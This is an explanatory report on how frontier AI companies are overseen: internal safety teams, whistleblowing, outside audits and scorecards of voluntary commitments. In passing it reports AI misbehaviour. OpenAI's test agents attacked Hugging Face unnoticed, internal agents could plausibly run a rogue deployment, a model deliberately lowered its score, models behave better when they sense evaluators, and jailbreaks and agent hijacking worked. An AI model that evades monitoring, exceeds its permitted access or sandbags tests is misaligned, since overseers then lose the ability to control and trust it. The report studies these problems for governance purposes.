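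Google DeepMind's councils consisted of the company's own senior people, so they could bring expertise from several departments but were not independent of management. The company is also a subsidiary of Alphabet, so a committee of Alphabet's board would have to oversee AI alongside search, advertising and its other businesses.

Meta's ownership makes independent oversight difficult. Zuckerberg chairs the board and controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so directors who displease him can lose their seats at the next election. A committee with no executives on it would usually count as independent, but it could still depend on him. This is presumably why the FTC wanted special rules for appointing and removing members of the privacy committee.

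### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 showed how easily a dispute about confidentiality can become one about safety. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. It later identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) collects the early coverage, including OpenAI's statement that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

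*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a letter in which the researchers gave their side to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more detail.

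Balesni was working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He wrote on X that he believed the company dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the company could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say what the researchers had shared.

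The two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers could have broken a rule about handling information while trying to make the company safer, and the company could have enforced the rule more strictly because it disliked what they were doing. OpenAI has good reasons for such rules, since its safety staff may know things that would help attackers. Removing the sensitive details is a sensible precaution, but it leaves one employee to judge what counts as sensitive. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell whether dismissal was fair.

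Whoever was right, the dismissals can make the remaining staff more guarded. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissals had weakened its culture of open disagreement. An employee who has to brief METR next month knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over something to do with sensitive information, but may not know which conversation the company objected to, so the safe course is to tell METR less. Outside evaluators rely on staff to tell them which records to ask for, so their reports would get worse even if nobody ordered staff to withhold information.

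OpenAI could reduce this fear without publishing any secrets. It could give staff a written list of what they may tell each evaluator, and name somebody outside the management chain who can settle doubtful cases in advance. It could also let the board committee read the investigation and state briefly whether it agreed with the dismissals. The Basel guidelines would call for something similar for a bank's chief risk officer, but the Joint Commitment has no such rule for anyone.

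### Where an employee can take a concern

OpenAI had already faced accusations of silencing staff. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to sign agreements promising never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had earned. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them, and said it had never taken away anyone's shares.

The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection centres on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. This is especially a problem under self-regulation, because a company that skips a promised safety test may have broken no law, so an employee who reveals this may have no legal protection. California's SB 53 now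 protects some of these employees, but the Joint Commitment adds no further protection.

The employees asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also wanted companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. The second request is harder for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed and might disclose something dangerous by mistake. Good internal channels would make public disclosures rarer.

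In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's safety framework at the time promised staff an anonymous way to report violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the complaint was about the officer. The route to the board matters because complaints about the officer would otherwise go only to the officer.

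A reporting channel can also work as intended and still change nothing. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face incident reached the company's executives, but they had nobody to appeal to who did not share the executives' deadline.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing employees who did certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had more formal authority than any AI company's safety team, and still struggled to use it. The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of this work. These authorised representatives stay on the company's payroll but must judge on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. Under an older system, representatives reported directly to the FAA. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing selected and managed them.

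Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 report on its inquiry cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the authorised representatives who responded had perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also had a strong financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made the airline's pilots train in a simulator.

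A Boeing engineer asked in a 2015 email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 an authorised representative raised concerns internally about MCAS activating repeatedly. According to the committee, colleagues dismissed these concerns or did not investigate them properly, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.

Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that required the FAA to approve individual representatives itself and exposed Boeing supervisors to civil penalties for interfering with the representatives' work. An AI company's internal team has neither protection under the Joint Commitment.

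Internal oversight under the Joint Commitment is in some respects weaker than the arrangement that failed at Boeing. Boeing's representatives applied written government standards, and the FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft or ground the fleet, as it eventually did. The Joint Commitment's internal teams act only for their employers and do not yet have common standards to apply.

Another difference is more favourable to AI developers. Boeing's customers were flying hundreds of MAX aircraft when the FAA grounded them, and the repair took well over a year. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, so an internal team that speaks up late may still prevent most of the harm. The team can't do so if the company has let people download the model, or if the harm happens during a test.

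An aircraft's design also changes slowly after certification, while an AI developer may replace its model within months. Permanent internal staff are more valuable as a result, because an outside inspector's knowledge quickly goes out of date. But managers also face a new deadline every few months, and each one gives them a new reason to pressure the people doing the checking.

### Seeing a problem first

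The main argument for internal oversight is that insiders see problems earliest, and events at Boeing and OpenAI support it. A Boeing engineer questioned MCAS almost three years before the first crash, and OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet about six weeks before the break-in. But the people who noticed the problem at each company didn't have the power to make anyone act.

Better oversight could fix part of this, though Schuett warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practices. The last condition is hard to meet in AI because a career bank auditor may not know what a suspicious transcript looks like, and an engineer who does know may want to go back to building models for the managers under review.

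A company could show whether its internal oversight works by publishing how many safety concerns staff raised in a year, how many led to a pause or a repair, and how long that took. Publishing these figures would not reveal trade secrets or help attackers. A low number of concerns could mean that the company had few problems or that staff were afraid to report them.

An anonymous survey about pressure would help to separate the two. Boeing ran one in 2016, two years before the first crash, and the results were worrying, but Congress learned of them only after two crashes had killed 346 people. At an AI company, the results should go directly to the board committee and the outside auditor.

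## How outside audit differs from self-checking

The main reason to hire an outside auditor is that the auditor has no manager at the company to please. What the auditor can find out depends on the job the company assigns, and people in the AI industry use "audit" for several quite different jobs.

### Testing a model, reviewing a report, checking a policy

An outside group can test a model by giving it tasks and recording what it does. Outsiders may bring tasks and expertise that the developer lacks, so they may find an ability or unwanted behavior that its staff missed. But they learn little about the company from these tests. If a model breaks into a simulated network, the testers know that it can hack, but not whether the developer would notice if it attacked a real one.

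An outside reviewer of a risk report judges whether the evidence supports the developer's argument that its models are safe enough. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work and found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, writing, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

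METR also wrote a version of this review that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, but some objections remained. Anthropic had relied on a survey, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of that kind. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research. Nobody could have found these problems by testing the model. However, Anthropic had been selling Opus 4.6 since February, so the criticism could improve the report but came too late to affect the release.

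An auditor can also check whether a company followed its own policy. Early in 2026 OpenAI faced a complaint that it had released a model without safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that no independent body could settle the question before release. An auditor with the authority to interpret the framework could have done so. The ruling would still have been little evidence of how dangerous the model was, because a company can fully comply with a weak policy.

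Auditors who check a policy usually look at a sample of records, and a small sample can miss a serious problem. Suppose a company's staff wrongly dismissed 20 of last year's 1,000 security alerts. An auditor who picks 20 alerts at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding none of the mistakes. The auditor would have to check about 140 alerts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

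The outside audits promised in the Joint Commitment are closest to a policy check, though the public may easily mistake them for something broader. METR had to correct a similar misunderstanding about its own work in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explaining that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

### A proposal for full audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors both verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against outside standards. The auditors would have secure access to information that the public can't see. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, now leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing.

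The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- people who deliberately misuse a model, for example to carry out cyberattacks
- models that behave in ways nobody intended, for example by deleting important files
- theft of or tampering with models and data
- harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that did little harm. They deliberately left broader effects on society off the list, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

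Outside auditors would examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This would have been useful at OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident, because examining any single component of the test would not have revealed the danger.

Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why a company's own checks are not enough. Besides the conflict of interest, they point to research on groupthink, in which members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. Developers also can't foresee every risk their systems pose to other people. An auditor that works with several companies can notice when two of them share a weakness and pass on a good safeguard from one to another. Publishing more information would not solve these problems, because some details should stay secret and many need an expert to interpret them.

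A strong argument for outside audit is that auditors see several companies. OpenAI's investigators knew their own systems better than any outside auditor could, but they had no way to compare them with Anthropic's. An auditor who had seen a contractor wrongly connect one developer's test to the internet would probably have asked the next developer about the same mistake.

Because auditors can investigate more or less thoroughly, the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

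| Level | Access and trust | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best existing practice, and the suggested baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
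| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with the auditor verifying more claims directly | The company's systems, processes and risks, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to take almost nothing on trust | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The levels would make it harder for a company to present a light review as a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) among the first audits to reach AAL-1. METR's evaluators, who had seen the redacted text, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, so no auditor can promise to catch a developer that is determined to mislead it.

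Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which would gain influence or business if audits became normal. The proposal is fairly candid about the drawbacks. Audits cost money, and if only careful companies pay for them, those companies will be at a disadvantage while careless ones continue to put the public at risk.

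### What each degree of access adds

An evaluator with the least access can only send questions to a finished model and read the answers, as any customer can. Most evaluators had only this access in December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. They can find harmful answers this way, but if the product refuses a request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters because a filter may not be running everywhere, as Anthropic discovered with its contractors.

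A developer can also give an evaluator a version of the model without its safeguards and the model's raw written reasoning. The evaluator can then measure what the model can do and sometimes learn why it acted as it did, as with Mythos Preview's deliberately lowered score.

Evaluators with access to a model's internals could use the interpretability tools that Anthropic used on Opus 4.6. Training records can show where a behavior came from, as when OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for working around broken tools. Governance records, such as the minutes of a release meeting, can show whether anyone with authority knew about a problem.

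All this material is of little use to an auditor who doesn't know where to look. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. Auditors "need access to people, primarily", he said. An engineer can, for example, quickly tell an auditor which log is misleading.

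Companies worry that auditors with so much access will leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share, although the auditor would then need a way to check the summary.

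METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR deeper access to assess whether AI agents used inside the companies might deliberately cause harm. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models, read the models' written reasoning and received non-public information about how the companies used them.

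A METR study of AI companies' internal agents concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without anyone at the company knowing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far, though this is METR's opinion of its own work. Nobody could have reached the study's conclusion by testing public products, because the question was about internal models and how well the companies monitored them.

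In July, less than four months after METR finished gathering evidence, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days without OpenAI knowing. The agents were running inside a test that OpenAI had started, which was not quite the deployment METR had described. Still, METR had identified the right weakness, but it could not make any of the four companies fix it.

The terms of the pilot also gave the companies some control over what the public learned. Each company received a private report and, as METR explained, could approve which of its non-public evidence METR used in the public report. METR responded by stating that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but METR has less reason than the companies to hide bad news.

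### What evaluators have done before releases

METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, have all tested models before their release, each with the developer's permission.

OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the ways METR examined, such as by speeding up AI research or escaping human control. OpenAI let METR see the model's written reasoning and answered a list of questions about how it had trained and tested the model. METR could not verify all the answers, so its conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's honesty. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its report before publication.

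The government institutes work under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the US and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the US institute found that well-known methods of getting round the model's safeguards worked in most cases. Anthropic released the model in October and the institutes published their findings in November, so the first customers didn't have the findings when they decided whether to use it.

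Brundage and colleagues report that in these tests the two institutes found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. In September 2025, OpenAI said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of ways around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI had given the institute versions of its models with fewer protections, along with the reasoning of the system that monitors them.

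CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could have reached the computer systems it was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws in the released version, which is a good reason to continue testing after release.

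The voluntary agreements don't give either institute the right to delay a release, or to insist on a test when a developer refuses, as Anthropic refused the British institute in September. This weakens the institutes' position even with companies that cooperate, because testers who want access to future models have a reason to be tactful about what they find.

Brundage and colleagues would not have government institutes do all the audits, even with stronger powers. They doubt that governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with AI development, and they think it unwise to concentrate so much control over AI in one institution. They would have private auditors do most of the work while governments set minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors. The British institute's record suggests that a government can build real expertise, so doubts about its skill seem weaker than doubts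 about whether it could handle the volume of audits.

### The auditors chosen so far

All six signatories of the Joint Commitment have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan reports. They also agreed to announce a timetable for their technical safety controls by the same day. They set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could sign a contract on the last day, receive no findings for two years and still have met its deadline. Like the internal teams, the auditors may start before there are any standards to check against.

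Anthropic has named several evaluators. It chose the consulting firm Accenture ten days before the signing, as Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. In October, Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access and said it was working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological threats. It was also in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

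Google, Meta and OpenAI had all worked with METR through its pilot study before they signed. OpenAI had also brought in METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face incident. These were single projects, and none was the continuing check on controls that the companies promised in September.

Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has said it takes no money from frontier developers. Accenture is a less obvious choice of evaluator because in December 2025 it announced a business partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic for its survival, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation because it sells clients help with Claude.

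Critics have also attacked METR's independence over personal ties rather than financial ones. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. These are reasonable points, but readers of METR's reports should still know about such ties.

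### Who pays the auditor

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually good evidence of what happens when a company chooses and pays its own inspector. Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report the results to the state regulator. Normally, each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year trial involving 473 factories. With the regulator's help, the researchers changed the rules for about half of the factories, chosen at random, and left the rest under the ordinary system for comparison.

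Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to the factories at random, so a factory could not shop for a lenient one. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, so auditors no longer had to please the factory to get paid. Engineers also repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements more closely.

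Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest auditors.

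The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They presumably cleaned up because the regulator now received accurate readings and could punish them.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show exactly how much each one contributed. But repeat checks would help because repeating even a fraction of the readings is likely to expose a dishonest auditor. If an auditor files ten false readings and engineers repeat one in five at random, the chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

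Parts of this would transfer well to AI. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a second evaluator could rerun a random sample of automated tests on the same version of the model. Interviews and judgments about whether a safety argument is convincing would be harder to repeat, though a second reviewer could at least read the same evidence.

Assigning auditors at random is harder. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but only a few groups can evaluate a frontier model, and a lottery might send a biology specialist to examine a company's defences against hackers. The body that runs the fund could instead choose the auditor for its skills, provided the developer has no say.

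Gujarat's audit system also had two advantages that the Joint Commitment lacks. The law set a numerical limit on emissions, so an auditor's reading showed whether a factory complied. And the factories could not refuse an audit. METR takes no money from developers, so it isn't tempted to please a paying client, but it still needs their permission to see anything. A developer that disliked one report could decline to take part in the next, and METR would lose the access that makes its work valuable.

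Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed after accounting frauds, as examples of what can happen when financial auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their income. There are so few frontier developers that nearly every AI auditor they pay will be in that position.

### Problems that better pay won't fix

Auditors have no agreed standard, so two competent teams could examine the same company and reach different conclusions. Eric Syphard, who leads AI work at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations fail to measure how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary with the wording of a request. Booz Allen sells evaluations itself, but readers can easily check his criticism against what an evaluator reports. Contracts between developers and evaluators are mostly confidential, and system cards sometimes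 don't name the evaluators, so outsiders often can't tell what an evaluator left out or why.

Qualified outside auditors are scarce. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody else can audit that role. This is probably too strict, since a good investigator can learn a lot by asking simple questions. But a team without anyone who has trained a large model would struggle to recognise a suspicious training record, and AI companies are competing to hire people with that experience.

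Placing evaluators inside a company, as Anthropic has done with METR's team, improves their access but may make them less willing to criticise. Chiodo pictures them going for Friday drinks with staff who become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A company could reduce the risk by rotating the team, but it would then lose people just as they had learned how its systems work.

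Confidentiality is another difficulty. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he said that Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that any such right defeats the purpose, but that goes too far, because an evaluator's report could contain instructions for an attack. Edwards's worry that redactions will be "a political and commercial question" is more persuasive, since a finding may be both unfavourable and proprietary. METR partly addresses this by stating whether the hidden material affected its conclusions.

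A model may also behave differently for an auditor. In August 2026 the nonprofit AI lab Transluce reported on an experiment in which researchers gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The average effects were small, but when the user appeared to work for an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. An auditor who tests a model from inside the company's offices could therefore see better behaviour than the public gets.

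Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behavior when it has no indication that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of ordinary use don't help anticipate new problems. Both are right, and an auditor could sample ordinary use to measure common failures and design tests for rare ones.

Even an accurate audit can become misleading within weeks, because developers keep changing their models. When METR published its criticism of Anthropic's argument about automated research in May 2026, it noted that neither the argument nor the review applied to Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had announced the month before.

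People may also expect more from an audit than it can deliver. Accountants call this the expectations gap. The public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, but the auditor promises less than that. The gap could be wider in AI. If a company announces that "our independent auditor found that our controls are operating as intended", it will sound as if somebody has declared its models safe, even if the auditor never tested one. An audit could then be worse than none, because customers and legislators might stop asking questions.

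### Proposed remedies

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-changing things such as governance at regular intervals, and would return after a major release or a serious incident. Software would monitor faster changes between audits. This would solve most of the problem of outdated audits, and the fixed label for each level of assurance would help reduce false reassurance, as long as companies quote the label.

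One proposal for protecting independence would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers and to work on standard terms, so that a company can't look for an auditor who asks for less. It would also impose a waiting period on people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. A long waiting period would worsen the shortage of experts, since former employees of AI companies are among the few people with the right skills. A compromise would be to let them audit any company except their former employer.

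They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accountants after Enron. It would inspect auditors' work and could take away their accreditation. The repeat measurements in Gujarat are a good argument for such a body, because auditors there behaved better when they knew somebody might check their readings. A separate proposal, for an industry body that would set the standards, raises the question of who controls it.

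To encourage developers to seek audits, governments could refuse to buy AI systems from unaudited companies, and insurers could charge those companies more. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors and researchers who probe systems in good faith, since a developer could otherwise threaten to sue someone who finds an embarrassing flaw.

Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when each tested the other's models for safety problems. Rival labs have the skills and computing power that other evaluators lack, and they have no reason to be lenient. But they have an obvious reason to exaggerate a competitor's faults. Peer review also could only cover model testing, because no developer would let a rival see its training records.

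Three bills before Congress would legally require AI companies to accept outside checks that now need their permission. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, internally or externally. Government evaluators would not depend on the company's fees or goodwill, but they might befriend its staff as easily as private auditors would. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

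## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary promises

Until Congress passes such a law, outside audits depend on companies keeping their word. The Joint Commitment is too new to tell whether its six signatories will. But five of them made similar promises at the White House in 2023, and researchers have since looked for evidence that the companies kept them.

### Conduct under the 2023 White House pledges

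*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by the end of 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. For example, the commitment on testing became three indicators: whether a company's own staff attacked its model to find weaknesses, whether outsiders did, and whether the tests covered all the dangers on the White House's list.

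A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to vague promises. Nobody had defined, for instance, what a company must do to protect children or "advance" privacy.

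The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13%. Companies published much more about what their models could do than about whether they were safe. All 16 described their models' capabilities, but only seven showed that their own staff had attacked their models in tests, and only five reported safety evaluations.

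Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score was 17% or 23%, depending on whether Palantir gets credit. The paper's abstract and results differ on this. At least ten companies scored zero.

A score of zero doesn't show that a company broke its promise. The company may protect its model weights well without disclosing how, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. But Wang and colleagues argue that companies could safely disclose more, because every available point for weight security was earned by at least one company.

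High scores can be misleading too. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies whose systems generate neither got the points automatically. A company may also have done what it promised for other reasons. For example, describing a model's abilities helps advertise it. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%, but the researchers suspect that the commitments matched what the first group was already doing. Without a comparison group of companies that never signed, nobody can tell how much the promises changed companies' behavior.

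The researchers recommend that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did to meet each commitment and which of those steps they would not otherwise have taken. The same exercise would be harder for the Joint Commitment, whose signatories did not promise to publish any results.

### How much the safety frameworks promise

A company can also keep its promises easily if it promises very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, examined how much 12 companies had promised. They scored each company's safety framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will".

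Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low, but the standard is demanding, and airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to meet their own standards, so it is fairer to compare AI companies with each other. A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Some of those commitments came from companies with less capable models, which may find ambitious promises easier to make.

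The companies scored especially poorly on audits. Seven, including OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, scored zero for internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest with 50%. On external audit, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising a yearly audit, but SaferAI had helped it write its framework. Anthropic scored 75% for promising roughly annual reviews of whether it followed its procedures. OpenAI scored 50%, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

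Several signatories of the Joint Commitment will therefore go well beyond their 2025 frameworks if they hire auditors as planned. But a good framework only shows what a company has promised. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The broadest recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers both promises and conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded the areas they knew and decided how much each indicator mattered, and the institute averaged the grades.

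Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which includes plans for controlling future systems that might match or exceed human abilities.

The three assessments give these results for the companies that later signed the Joint Commitment:

| Company | 2023 pledges with public evidence | Safety framework score, 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
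|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The rankings' broad agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because all three assessments rely heavily on what companies publish, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence when it assessed safety frameworks. A company whose documents make its practices sound better than they are could do well in all three. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are true. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

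Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute also campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its fears. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A careful company might have good reasons not to do either.

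These two indicators can't explain most of the low grades, because both belong to the information-sharing area. The reviewers' freedom to set their own weights is a bigger problem. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed or a few harsh ones lowered the average.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls. That is a reasonable complaint about tests of a model without those controls, but it doesn't explain Mistral's failure to publish the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit in 2024. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that broke this promise, including Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. In June 2026 the institute still found no framework from either. Outsiders could establish this breach without access to the companies,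 because the promise was to publish a framework by a set date.

### Promises that companies weakened

Companies can also rewrite promises they no longer want to keep. The institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

Anthropic said its original safety framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind its models, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise also covered deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

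Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends safety measures for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company will follow them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

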